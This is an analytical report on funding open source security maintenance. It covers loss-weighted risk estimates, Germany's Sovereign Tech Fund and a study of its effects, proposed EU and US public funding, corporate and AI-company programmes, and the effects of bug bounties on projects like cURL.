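A cause's share of incidents can differ greatly from its share of expected losses. Suppose 10,000 small intrusions a year cost $100,000 each, or $1 billion in total. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker uses a flaw in a very widely used component and does $50 billion of damage. The expected cost of that attack is also $1 billion a year.

Unpaid fixes cause 1% of the small intrusions, which accounts for $10 million in losses. If there is a 30% chance that paying for faster repairs would have prevented the large attack, unpaid fixes also account for $300 million of its expected cost. They would then account for 15.5% of expected losses, despite causing only 1% of incidents. Ten years of records would probably not show this, because there is an 82% chance that the large attack would not occur in that time.

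The result depends heavily on the assumed 30% chance that paid repair would have prevented the large attack. If the chance is only 5%, the share of losses falls to 3%, and at 1% the weighting makes no difference. Cisco Talos points out that one flaw in a shared component can allow mass exploitation across industries, but late repair is not necessarily the cause. With Log4Shell and React2Shell, nearly all the recorded attacks came after the flaw was public. The next very expensive attack could also come through a commercial product or a cloud company.

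Models of cyber losses often replace the single large attack with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which huge losses are rare but make up much of the total. A standard choice is the Pareto distribution, where the costliest fraction q of incidents accounts for q^(1 − 1/α) of all losses, and a lower α means a heavier tail. The costliest 1% of incidents cause 10% of losses when α is 2 and 46% when α is 1.2. The share of losses due to unpaid fixes could then depend mostly on what caused that 1%. When α is 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite, and the estimated share depends on where the analyst caps losses.

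Ransomware data gives some reason to raise the estimate. VulnCheck traced 56.4% of ransomware flaws to zero-day attacks, and using that figure as the third input raises the current estimate from 0.9% to 1.7%. Weighting attacks by loss could plausibly make the share several times larger still, but no dataset shows how often late fixes caused the most expensive attacks.

### Attackers who switch routes

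An attacker blocked by a timely fix may still get in another way, such as by buying a password. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses the distinction between "etiologic" cases, to which an exposure contributed, and "excess" cases, which would not have occurred without it. The four-input formula counts intrusions to which an unpaid fix contributed, including some that would have happened anyway. To exclude those, the share has to be multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the fraction of blocked attackers who get in by another route. If half of them do, 0.9% becomes 0.45% and 14% becomes 7%.

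Nobody has measured s. In Verizon's data, exploits rose and stolen credentials fell, which suggests switching, though changes in Verizon's categories and sources may explain part of both trends. Mandiant also describes attackers as shifting their strategies. Pesoli and colleagues note that someone who wants to compromise a package registry could buy credentials, recruit an insider, deceive a maintainer or set up a fake company, and each may be cheaper than developing a zero-day.

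Market prices suggest that these alternatives are far from perfect. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, and prices had multiplied as the big vendors made their products harder to attack. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if tricking the target over the phone worked as well. Hardening products evidently makes attacks on them more expensive, even if it doesn't end them. But these prices are for attacks on unusual targets, such as a government minister's iPhone. A criminal willing to rob any clinic he can get into has many more options, so s is probably higher for ordinary crime.

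AI could raise or lower s. An AI agent can try stolen passwords, phishing and exploits against the same clinic with little extra effort, which makes closing one route less useful. Guru and colleagues describe the agent in the 2025 espionage campaign as making real-time decisions about what to do next. But AI could also make a repair more useful. If Murphy and Stone are right that a shortage of skilled people has limited the number of attacks, an intruder who fails at one clinic currently attacks another instead, so the repair only changes which clinic is broken into. Once AI lets intruders attack every clinic worth robbing, they have no other victims to switch to, and a repair that keeps them out of one clinic is more likely to reduce the total number of break-ins.

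### Whether repair can exhaust the supply of flaws

A paid team might also fix a hundred flaws and leave attackers with plenty of others. In Anderson's example, Brian finds many bugs but probably not the one that Paddy, the attacker, has found. How much the fixes help depends on how often defenders and attackers independently find the same flaw.

The RAND study that Pesoli and colleagues cite found that zero-days can survive for years, which suggests that separate searchers seldom found the same ones. AI may have changed this. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, says that people report "maybe a third" of valid security bugs more than once at Samba, an open source network file-sharing project. He was replying to Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who had seen independent groups using AI report the same flaw before its patch came out. Another participant in the discussion doubted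 that duplicates were common, having reported a dozen or so flaws to one project without anyone calling them duplicates (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). But an overloaded project may not reply at all, so this is weak evidence that duplicates are rare.

Bagnall's figure gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain unreported. Suppose reports arrive at random and every flaw that current tools can find is equally likely to be reported. For a third of the reported flaws to have more than one report, the findable flaws must average about 0.76 reports each, which means 47% of them have had no report yet. Twice as many reports would leave 22% unreported, and three times as many would leave 10%.

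The real share of undiscovered flaws is probably higher than this estimate, because most duplicate reports are of easy flaws, while hard ones stay hidden. Prompt patching biases the estimate in the other direction, because nobody reports a flaw again once it is fixed. Still, the calculation suggests that a given tool can have few flaws left to find in an unchanging program after a few rounds of searching.

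Better tools find flaws that earlier ones missed. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* compares two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos, on about a thousand open source code collections. Opus 4.6 produced around 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos produced 595. Mythos also took full control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. A crash is often not a usable vulnerability, but a team that had fixed everything Opus 4.6 could find would still have had more work to do when Mythos arrived.

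Attackers don't seem to be short of flaws either. VulnCheck found that about 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication in the first half of 2026. That was in line with its figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown enormously. If attackers use roughly the same number of flaws however many exist, removing some may have more effect on which flaws they use than on how many break-ins they commit.

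This affects the fourth input of the formula. If a paid team has a one-in-three chance of finding the flaw that an attacker has found, and fixes 56% of what it finds, paid labour stops 19% of these attacks instead of the assumed 50%. That lowers the current estimate from 0.9% to 0.3%. An attacker who keeps spare flaws is even harder to stop. If the attacker has three in the same component and the team has an independent one-in-three chance of finding each, it finds all three only 4% of the time. This rises to 73% if thorough searching raises the chance for each flaw to 90%.

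Garfinkel and Dafoe's result implies that a small increase in funding may achieve very little against a persistent attacker, while a large one could keep the attacker out. To do that, the team has to find and fix flaws faster than developers add new ones. Murphy and Stone note that real systems rarely stay fixed, and that even a security repair can introduce a new vulnerability. The team is most likely to succeed with a small, stable component like the one that resizes the clinic's photographs, and much less likely to succeed with a large project that adds features every month.

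## What public grants and sovereign tech funds achieve

No single company has much reason to hire a team to maintain a component like the clinic's, so some governments have started paying for this work, and Germany has done the most.

### How Germany's agency chooses and pays

The German economics ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022. Since November 2024 the fund has been the main programme of a larger Sovereign Tech Agency. The fund buys specified work under public procurement law and pays as a project completes each milestone, according to a case study by Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website. Contracts last six to 24 months and start at €50,000, a minimum the agency lowered from €150,000 in response to feedback. They have no upper limit, but the largest have been around €1 million.

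The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund*, a guide for applicants, lists the fund's selection criteria. Reviewers ask how many other technologies use a component, which parts of society rely on it, whether the plan is realistic and whether the applicants know the code. They also look for "vulnerability", meaning that important work is underfunded, not that the code has a security flaw. The fund doesn't pay for prototypes, apps for ordinary users, or work that another public body already finances.

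The Sovereign Tech Fund takes up to ten weeks to make a first decision on an application. Agency staff and outside experts then spend up to eight weeks refining the proposal, and legal review and contracting take up to eight more, so work begins about six months after the application. Maintainers must reach a milestone before they can send an invoice, and payment can take 30 days after approval, according to the fund. A volunteer who gives up other work to take a contract may therefore need savings.

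This process suits projects that are organised enough to apply. A component whose last maintainer has left has nobody to write a proposal, and Lasse Collin, who was struggling to maintain XZ Utils in 2022, might not have managed to write one either. The €50,000 minimum also excludes small repairs. By the lower estimate, an average project in Anthropic's backlog needs about eight days of work, which would cost far less. A foundation could apply on behalf of many such projects at once, but it would first have to find them.

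The agency's other programmes fill some of these gaps. According to Wikiwand's *Sovereign Tech Agency*, its fellowship supports individual maintainers under a "Maintainer-in-Residence" model, so someone who looks after several small components doesn't need a separate contract for each. The Sovereign Tech Resilience programme looks for vulnerabilities and helps fix them, partly through bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. The agency also paid for the 2024 audit that led PHP's developers to their memory problem.

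By 2025 the fund had committed over €24.6 million to more than 60 projects, or roughly €400,000 each. Its portfolio has since grown to 187 projects. If the average has stayed the same, the total is now about €77 million, which suggests current spending in the low tens of millions of euros a year. Some of this money goes to long-term development. In November 2026 the agency put more than €1 million into work at Let's Encrypt, a free provider of website certificates, on a new kind of certificate meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers (announcement carried by Newsroom America). That work may well be worth funding, but it doesn't reduce maintainers' backlogs of unfixed flaws.

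### What the money changed in four projects

Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the agency, tried to measure the fund's effect in a July 2026 thesis. She studied the four projects from the pilot round that had the longest record after funding. They were PyPI and RubyGems, the main registries for Python and Ruby components; Fortran, a programming language used in science; and cURL. Together they keep their code in 12 online repositories. The contracts paid for different kinds of work. PyPI's was mostly for new features, while cURL's covered 122 known bugs and support for newer versions of the web's transfer protocol.

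To estimate what would have happened without the money, Domenech Burin compared the funded projects with 62 unfunded repositories. She picked these from a list of a million heavily used projects because they resembled the funded ones in measures such as how many other programs depended on them. The basic method, called synthetic control, builds a weighted mix of unfunded projects whose activity closely tracked the funded project's before the grant. Suppose a funded registry's code changes had always been close to 70% of project A's plus 30% of project B's. If A makes 100 changes in the quarter after the grant and B makes 200, the registry's expected total without the grant is 130. If it actually makes 300, the estimated effect is 170.

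Her main results use a more general version that can handle several funded projects with different starting dates. It finds trends that the unfunded repositories share, measures how closely each funded repository followed those trends before its contract, and uses that relationship to project the funded repository's activity forward.

The table shows the results for each quarter. A commit is a recorded change to the code. A change request is a proposed change that somebody must review, and merging it means accepting it. An issue is a bug report or feature request. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the funding did nothing.

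| Outcome | Estimated effect of funding | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Merged change requests | +176% | 0.040 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| New change requests | +138% | 0.038 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

Domenech Burin reports the last three effects only as logarithms. The percentages here come from the formula she uses for the other effects, (e^δ − 1) × 100, where δ is the estimated effect on the logarithm of the outcome.

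As expected, paying people to change code produced more changes. If volunteers did less once somebody else was paying, as some fear, the drop was too small to cancel out the paid work. The number of contributors barely changed, so the extra activity seems to have come mostly from people who were already involved.

The results for closed issues and releases matter more for security but are harder to interpret. Funded projects may have closed more than twice as many issues as they otherwise would have, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Even taken at face value, the averages could mean a faster-growing backlog. A project that would have received 100 issues in a quarter and closed 90 would instead receive 349 and close 204, so its backlog would grow by 145 instead of 10. Domenech Burin offers this interpretation and a more positive one, that new development attracts users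 who report bugs and request features. She also notes that AI-generated reports have made issue counts noisier.

The number of releases may have fallen by almost half. She reports this as not significant, although the p-value of 0.059 would pass the 10% threshold, the loosest listed under her table. A fall would be bad news if it meant that finished patches were taking longer to reach users, but it could also mean that projects put more changes into each release. The model tracked releases poorly even before the funding began, so this estimate deserves little weight.

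The exact sizes of the other effects do not support strong conclusions either, and Domenech Burin treats them as "directional signals". Five of the 12 repositories belong to PyPI, so this is closer to a study of four cases than of 12. She also tested seven outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by seven, and only the effects on new issues and commits would pass it. The description of the data also contains at least one error. It counts 54 quarters before funding, but the records start in 2015, fewer than 50 quarters ago.

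A bigger problem is that projects chose to apply. A team that writes a proposal probably has a plan and people free to carry it out, so its activity might have risen without the funding. Domenech Burin says the best comparison would be with projects that the agency shortlisted but couldn't afford to fund. She couldn't use them because they hadn't agreed to take part in research. The agency could make this comparison possible in future studies by asking for consent on the application form.

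Her employer has an obvious interest in a good result, though she published her materials and reported the disappointing outcomes along with the others. She suggests they may reflect how the agency divides its work, since its fellowship is meant to support people and its vulnerability programme to fix critical flaws. That is a reasonable explanation for the results on contributor numbers, but it is less convincing for closed issues, because clearing old bugs was the main purpose of cURL's contract.

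None of the seven outcomes measures security, so the study doesn't show whether funded projects patched vulnerabilities sooner or whether attacks on them succeeded less often. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) suggests using automated ratings of projects' security practices to study the effects of funding. The number of days from a private vulnerability report to a released patch would be a more direct measure, and the agency could require funded projects to record it. Its contracts currently end with a report on the investment's impact, the difficulties and the next steps, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Those reports may be informative, but they have no comparison group.

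### The proposed European fund

GitHub commissioned a study of whether the German model would work for the whole European Union. The study, *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure* (Gates, Tridgell and colleagues, July 2025), recommended at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year, enough to employ about 250 maintainers at €200,000 each. One year's funding would roughly cover the highest estimate of the cost of clearing Anthropic's backlog, if the fund spent it on nothing else.

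GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* concedes that the sum would still fall short of the total need for maintenance. It is meant to attract more money from companies and national governments, which could all pay into the same pool. In the more modest of the proposed designs, a consortium of member states would run the fund and could apply for additional money from the EU budget.

In May 2026 OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026) asked EU lawmakers to make the fund a priority in the 2028–2034 budget. The letter had 50 signatories, including Mercedes-Benz, Red Hat, Mozilla and GitHub. They promised to support the projects Europe depends on, but none committed to a sum in the letter. Some would also benefit from the fund, because they might receive money from it or because they sell products built on the components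 it would maintain.

The European Commission responded in June with part of what they wanted. Its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) announces an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to pay for the upkeep and security of essential components. The EU's cybersecurity agency would help list the most exposed dependencies, which could identify neglected components whose maintainers would never have applied for a grant. The Commission admits that the €800 million it has allocated to open source in the current budget period lacks a focus on long-term sustainability.

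The Open Source Initiative (OSI) thinks the instrument answers its call for a European fund. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) is more guarded and says the strategy's success depends on binding rules and long-term funding. According to dri.es' *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*, the strategy comes with €2 billion for open source over seven years, but that money covers much more than maintenance, and the strategy is not a law.

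The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission* (2026) propose to judge the instrument by the share of listed dependencies that receive active support. This is a weak measure because it could reach 100% without any patch arriving sooner.

As of late 2026, the European fund exists only as a pilot. The German agency runs it with money from the EU and its own budget, and was asking developers until 30 November which technologies the fund should look at (Sovereign Tech Agency, *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*). European leaders were still negotiating the 2028–2034 budget that month. A similarly named proposal, the €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, would be more than 140 times as large, but it would buy stakes in AI and quantum computing companies rather than pay maintainers (*European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, 2026).

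### American public money

The United States has also spent public money on open source security, but has mostly avoided paying for routine repairs. Since 2022, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, has offered grants to build lasting organisations around open source projects. It later added a programme for the projects' safety and security. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, applied to that programme for $1.5 million over two years to develop automatic checks on every package uploaded. The NSF recommended the grant, but the Python Software Foundation withdrew its application in October 2025.

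The foundation objected to a condition that it promise not to run any programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in violation of federal anti-discrimination law, as the government interpreted it. The condition covered all of the foundation's activities, and the NSF could have reclaimed money the foundation had already spent. In January 2026, Anthropic gave the foundation the same amount as the NSF grant.

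The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the military research agency DARPA, awarded about $30 million in prizes to teams that built AI systems to find and patch flaws in open source code. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems searched programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The teams then published their systems for anyone to use, and DARPA offered further prizes for using them in critical software.

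The challenge showed early on that machines could write patches cheaply. But the patches only had to pass automatic tests, without the maintainer review that slows real repairs.

Other federal efforts have faded. After Log4Shell, the Biden administration started an Open-Source Software Security Initiative and hired well-known specialists at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CyberScoop reported that by June 2026 those specialists had left and the initiative showed no visible sign of activity. The agency's acting director said it was speeding up hiring in critical areas. A bill to make open source security a formal duty of the agency has stalled since 2022, though Congress ordered a briefing on whether to set up an open source office. Even at their height, these efforts mostly produced guidance and coordination. Stenberg doubts that official advice makes "any big dent",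 because people forget it within two years.

### Whether governments should pay

The usual argument for public money is that shared software components are a public good, so governments should fund them. GitHub compares them to roads and bridges, but a German road mostly serves people in Germany, while a German grant to cURL protects everyone who uses it. This makes it harder to justify one country paying for the work.

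In the worked example with 1,000 firms, suppose 4% of the losses from a failure would fall on Germany. Acting only for itself, Germany would spend about $600,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of failure to 0.25%, compared with 10% if a lone firm paid. If the EU bore 17% of the losses, it would cut the chance to 0.06%. The ideal for all users together is 0.01%, so a single large country acting out of self-interest can achieve most of the possible reduction in risk. But governments can free-ride on each other just as companies do. Under Varian's model, one government would pay the whole bill, presumably the United States, whose public programmes have been shrinking.

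A serious weakness of grants is that they are slow. A project that applied on the day Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026 would have started its funded work in October. A six-month selection process is too slow for Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws. A fellowship can avoid this delay by paying people before the emergency, as a city pays firefighters before there is a fire. This works less well for a contract that lists its tasks up to two years ahead, because a maintainer who has promised new features may have to finish them to get paid while security reports pile up. A contract could reserve, say, a fifth of its hours for urgent repairs and pay for those hours whatever flaws are reported.

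Public budgets also depend on politics. When the German parliament failed to pass a 2025 budget before the elections, the agency warned applicants to expect to wait several months longer than the usual six. In the United States, a change of president undid much of the federal work. An EU fund with a seven-year budget would be steadier, but it could not start until 2028, when maintainers will probably face very different AI systems. Politics can also affect which components get funded. The Commission wants the maintenance instrument to give Europe the ability to "fork" projects, or continue them separately under new control. That would be useful if a foreign owner cut Europe off, but it could also divert money to European alternatives and away from the components attackers are most likely to exploit.

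Software still needs maintenance after a grant ends. A grant that pays for new features leaves maintainers with more code to look after and perhaps more bug reports, as in Domenech Burin's results. The EU's Next Generation Internet initiative has spent about €190 million on more than 1,700 projects since 2018. The Commission cites a study by the consultancy Gartner in which 74% of the projects successfully continued after their first grant and 32% obtained renewed or additional funding. That is a fairly good record for small and often experimental projects, but it would be a poor one for components that hospitals rely on. This is less of a problem when a grant pays for repairs. The 122 bugs in cURL will not need fixing again, whereas somebody has to maintain the new protocol options for as long as people use them.

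Critics also worry that public money crowds out company funding. The agency's criteria could encourage this, because a component with a generous sponsor no longer counts as underfunded, and a company that expects the government to step in has less reason to become that sponsor. But €50 million a year is less than 1% of what organisations are estimated to spend on open source, and few companies could count on the fund choosing the component they need. Crowding out is more plausible for a single well-known project than for open source as a whole. Domenech Burin's data can't show whether it happens, because they record activity and not who paid for it.

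Pooled financing brings companies into the fund and is meant to keep them from cutting their own contributions when public money arrives. It would do so more reliably if the public share depended on theirs. If a fund matched users' contributions to a component euro for euro, a company that cut its contribution by €100,000 would reduce the component's funding by €200,000, whereas an unconditional grant would help offset the cut. However, matching directs public money to components that companies already care about, so an obscure library with thousands of users but no sponsor would get nothing. A fund could reserve part of its budget for such libraries.

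## What company sponsorship, pledges and bug bounties have bought

Companies that use open source have also paid for its upkeep voluntarily, often after a scare. In April 2014, less than three weeks after Heartbleed became public, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or at least $3.9 million in total. OpenSSL was among the first recipients, along with OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The OpenSSL grant paid for developers' time and an audit, so it helped with nearly every stage of repair. In 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced the initiative with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

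OpenSSL's workload has since grown again. Its security inbox now gets about 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026).

### Alpha-Omega and the March 2026 donation

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that began in 2022 with money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, pays for audits and for security staff inside open source projects. It has made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, or about $290,000 each, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). A security director at Amazon, one of the donors, credits it with helping to fix critical vulnerabilities in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and in PyPI. These examples don't show how much sooner patches arrived.

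In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave another $12.5 million, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage. Amazon gave $2.5 million of it. The main aim is to help maintainers sort and fix the flaws that AI finds. Spent entirely on salaries of $200,000, the money would employ 62 maintainers for a year. It would cover the lowest estimate of the cost of clearing Anthropic's backlog, $11 million, but less than a quarter of the highest. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem, and that maintainers also needed OpenSSF's help with processing reports.

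GitHub gives smaller sums to more projects. Its Secure Open Source Fund ties money to "verified security outcomes", according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026). In the spring 2026 round, each project got $10,000, cloud computing credits and three weeks of security training. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* reports that the first 138 projects published 191 new CVEs and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords left in public code. The work on leaked secrets may matter more than it seems to, because the AI models that reached real systems in the summer of 2026 mostly reused exposed credentials. The CVE count is harder to interpret because it also rises when people search more thoroughly for vulnerabilities.

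Companies announced at least five further coalitions between May and July 2026. The largest sum behind any of them is the $5 billion from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat for Lightwell. But Lightwell's stated purpose is to serve Red Hat's business customers, so the $5 billion is little indication of what upstream maintainers will receive.

### What AI companies supply themselves

AI companies offer far more in services than in cash. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak security tools, 80 times the value of the March donation. It wants defenders to use up the full amount within six months, according to The Drop Times' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* (2026). Maintainers can apply, but OpenAI is initially favouring American organisations of any kind that have few security resources.

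Access to an AI model makes it cheaper to find flaws and draft patches. In an example based on Pesoli and colleagues' model, making the search for flaws free cut the cost of a fix by only 4%, while making patches free cut it by about a third. Wider access can also create work. Linux founder Linus Torvalds complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

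OpenAI's Patch the Planet, launched in June, supplies people as well. *From the maintainers*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, offers selected projects a week of one engineer's time. The firm's engineers check every finding before reporting it and write patches and tests if the maintainers want them. OpenAI adds subscriptions and model credits, and the maintainers decide what to accept.

During the first week, Trail of Bits proposed 64 changes across 19 projects and maintainers accepted 37, according to its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of these added tests or features. The firm also privately reported eight flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking component, and the project's maintainers wrote and merged fixes for all eight within hours. Evidently, a project with available maintainers can fix flaws very quickly when it receives good reports.

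Later results came more slowly. By August, Trail of Bits' *Issues found* listed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, with 466 fixes merged and another 213 proposed. The page labels the other 1,357 "reported + confirmed", which apparently means they have no fix yet, since the three counts add up to the total. The merged share is 23%, almost twice Glasswing's 12%, but the comparison is rough because the programmes count different things and the 2,036 include rejected reports.

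Anthropic's OSS Scanner mostly supplies findings. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the cURL team assessed all 45 vulnerabilities the service reported in November and confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Many reports included a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. But a researcher at Anthropic had already used the same tool to find cURL's first high-severity flaw in three years, which the project fixed in October. Under rare conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run commands on the computer of someone uploading a file.

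| Programme | What it supplies | Stages it mainly helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega | Cash, audits and security staff | Any stage, depending on the grant |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | $10,000, credits and training | Prevention and handling reports |
| Daybreak access | Subsidised use of AI models | Finding and drafting patches |
| Patch the Planet | An engineer's time, plus credits | Finding, confirming, patching and testing |
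| OSS Scanner | Free scans with some patches | Finding, and some patching |

Maintainers still do most of the review and release work under all three of the AI companies' programmes. Cash could pay for more of their time on this work, if they have time to spare.

### FFmpeg and Google

In October 2025 a dispute broke out over who should fix the flaws that a company's AI finds. Google's AI had reported a medium-severity flaw in FFmpeg, a component that many products use to play and convert video. The flaw was in code that decodes video from *Rebel Assault II*, a 1990s computer game. FFmpeg's developers quickly patched it but objected that volunteers must write the fixes while large companies generate the reports, according to TechSpot. They called the stream of minor findings "CVE slop". Google's researchers were also testing a policy of announcing a discovery within a week and starting a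 90-day countdown, whether or not a patch was ready.

Google argued that deadlines speed up repairs and make developers accountable. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard defended publication as a public good, even if it temporarily adds to maintainers' work. The flaw can still do harm despite the game's age, because an attacker can build a file in the game's format and upload it to any website whose copy of FFmpeg will try to decode it.

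Both sides have a point, because they are partly answering different questions. Users are better off knowing about a flaw that an attacker's AI could find next week. But a deadline doesn't give a volunteer more time to fix it, and Google has far more resources to write the patch. In the cost example, checked reports with good patches cut a volunteer's work on each fix from 24 hours to six. However, strictly requiring finders to pay for repairs could backfire if companies responded by searching less or not reporting what they found.

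Reports can also lead a maintainer to quit. Nick Wellnhofer stopped maintaining libxml2, a component in nearly every operating system and browser, citing both the volume of minor security reports and the lack of pay.

### Sponsors, the Open Source Pledge and a month without reports

Many of the companies that depend on these components pay nothing for them. Mark Atwood, a former Amazon employee, wrote that he spent about a week a year there stopping colleagues from mishandling relations with FFmpeg, and that a vice-president had refused to help fund the project. Apple has shipped cURL with its computers since 2001 but has never sponsored it, according to Stenberg's *25 years on Apple computers* (2026).

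Sponsorships are usually small. Two companies that recently became gold sponsors of cURL each pay $1,000 a month, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Employing one developer at $200,000 a year would take 17 such sponsors. Across the organisations in Carter and Woodward's funding data, individual maintainers received about $6.5 million, enough for 32 such salaries. cURL has full-time staff mainly because some companies buy support contracts.

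The Open Source Pledge, which the software company Sentry launched in 2024, is meant to make larger payments normal. Members promise to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ, and to publish what they paid. A company with 100 developers would therefore fund one maintainer at $200,000 a year. Members would need to employ 27,000 developers in total, a small fraction of the world's programmers, to raise $54 million, the highest estimate for Anthropic's backlog. But members risk only their reputation if they break the promise. They also choose whom to pay, so the clinic's photo component would get money only if somebody at a member company had noticed it.

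In *The pressure*, published in May 2026, Stenberg asked companies to pay for more cURL developers and predicted that nothing significant would change. He admitted he was somewhat jealous of projects that got money to hire engineers after shipping a disastrous bug.

The cURL team accepted no vulnerability reports that July, though paying customers kept their support. The pause came close to testing what companies do when free labour stops. Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that no new company bought a support contract, and concludes that commercial users weren't worried. They may have been right not to worry about a single month. A large company would also struggle to approve a new contract in the six weeks or so between the announcement and the end of the pause. The result fits the free-riding model, but a longer or permanent withdrawal might have had a different effect.

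The pause did little visible harm. The team had feared that many saved-up reports would arrive at once, possibly over 30 at May's rate of more than one a day. Only seven arrived in the first week of August, and one of them was a real vulnerability of low severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. The relief was brief, since the October release had to fix 22 vulnerabilities.

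### Why bug bounties pay for finding

Bug bounties mostly pay people to find bugs. Finding bugs is easier to pay for than fixing them, because the finder can work without permission and the sponsor pays only for valid reports. A fix needs the maintainers' approval, may take months, and can involve many people whose contributions are hard to separate.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a pool funded by software companies, has awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to discoveries and 20%, or about $300,000, to repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne, which runs the pool, stopped taking submissions in spring 2026 because AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Node.js then had to pause its own rewards because it has no independent budget for them, according to the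 project's announcement, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

The same pool paid for cURL's rewards. Between April 2019 and January 2026, researchers earned just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. That figure leaves out the time maintainers spent checking reports, and the share of reports that were real fell from more than 15% in the early years to less than 5% in 2025. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF suggested in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a report might take a maintainer two to eight hours. If so, each real flaw required up to 53 hours of checking in the early years and between 40 and 160 hours at the 2025 rate. At $100 an hour, checking would have cost $4,000 to $16,000 per real flaw in 2025, several times the reward. Someone whose reports were right one time in 20 could expect to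 earn about $57 per report, probably far more than it cost to generate one with an AI model.

Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January 2026. The number of reports then fell substantially, but he had also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so ending the rewards may not have been the only reason. He returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and by May reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Most were now detailed and accurate. Reports of invented flaws had practically disappeared, which could be due to better models as much as to the end of the bounty.

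He suspects that money attracted many of the bad reports. Money can't be the whole explanation, because other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node.js, saw no similar increase in 2025. cURL no longer needs to pay people to look for flaws. Its October release fixed more than twice as many flaws as the previous one, and the project paid none of the people who found them.

*Bug Bounties and FOSS*, a study by Ellis and Bollampalli published by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, had warned about some of this before the flood of reports. It combined data on 3,707 active projects with interviews of 62 maintainers, bounty hunters and other specialists. Ellis and Bollampalli found that bounties can bring mature projects more and better reports and attract skilled researchers. At an understaffed project, a bounty can draw attention to flaws that nobody has time to fix. It can also weaken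 the custom of helping for free, because outsiders get paid for finding faults while volunteers get nothing for repairing them. They advise "Bounty Last, not First", after a project has the staff to handle the reports. The study relies heavily on interviews and doesn't measure how the same project performs with and without a bounty. But cURL's experience suggests the advice may be too mild, because reports overwhelmed the project even though it had full-time staff and a mature security process.

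### Whether pay adds hours

Paying maintainers helps only if they do more security work as a result. Economists have long worried that small payments might lead people to do less, by turning a favour into a badly paid job. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students 50 quiz questions. Those paid nothing per answer solved about 28, those offered a tiny sum for each correct answer solved 23, and those offered ten times as much solved about 35. Taking a quiz is very different from maintaining software for a decade, so this is at most a reason to be careful with token rewards.

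A 2023 working paper by Annamaria Conti and colleagues, *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, studied about 100,000 GitHub users after the site introduced sponsorship. Developers who signed up became more productive, even before anyone sponsored them. Once they received money, they kept coding as much as before but produced less innovative work and did less for the community. The overall effect on output still seemed positive. The decline in community work is the worrying result for security, because answering strangers' reports is closer to community work than to writing new code. However, developers chose whether to sign up, and most sponsorships are far smaller than a salary.

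The much larger contracts from Germany's fund don't seem to have driven contributors away, judging by Domenech Burin's results.

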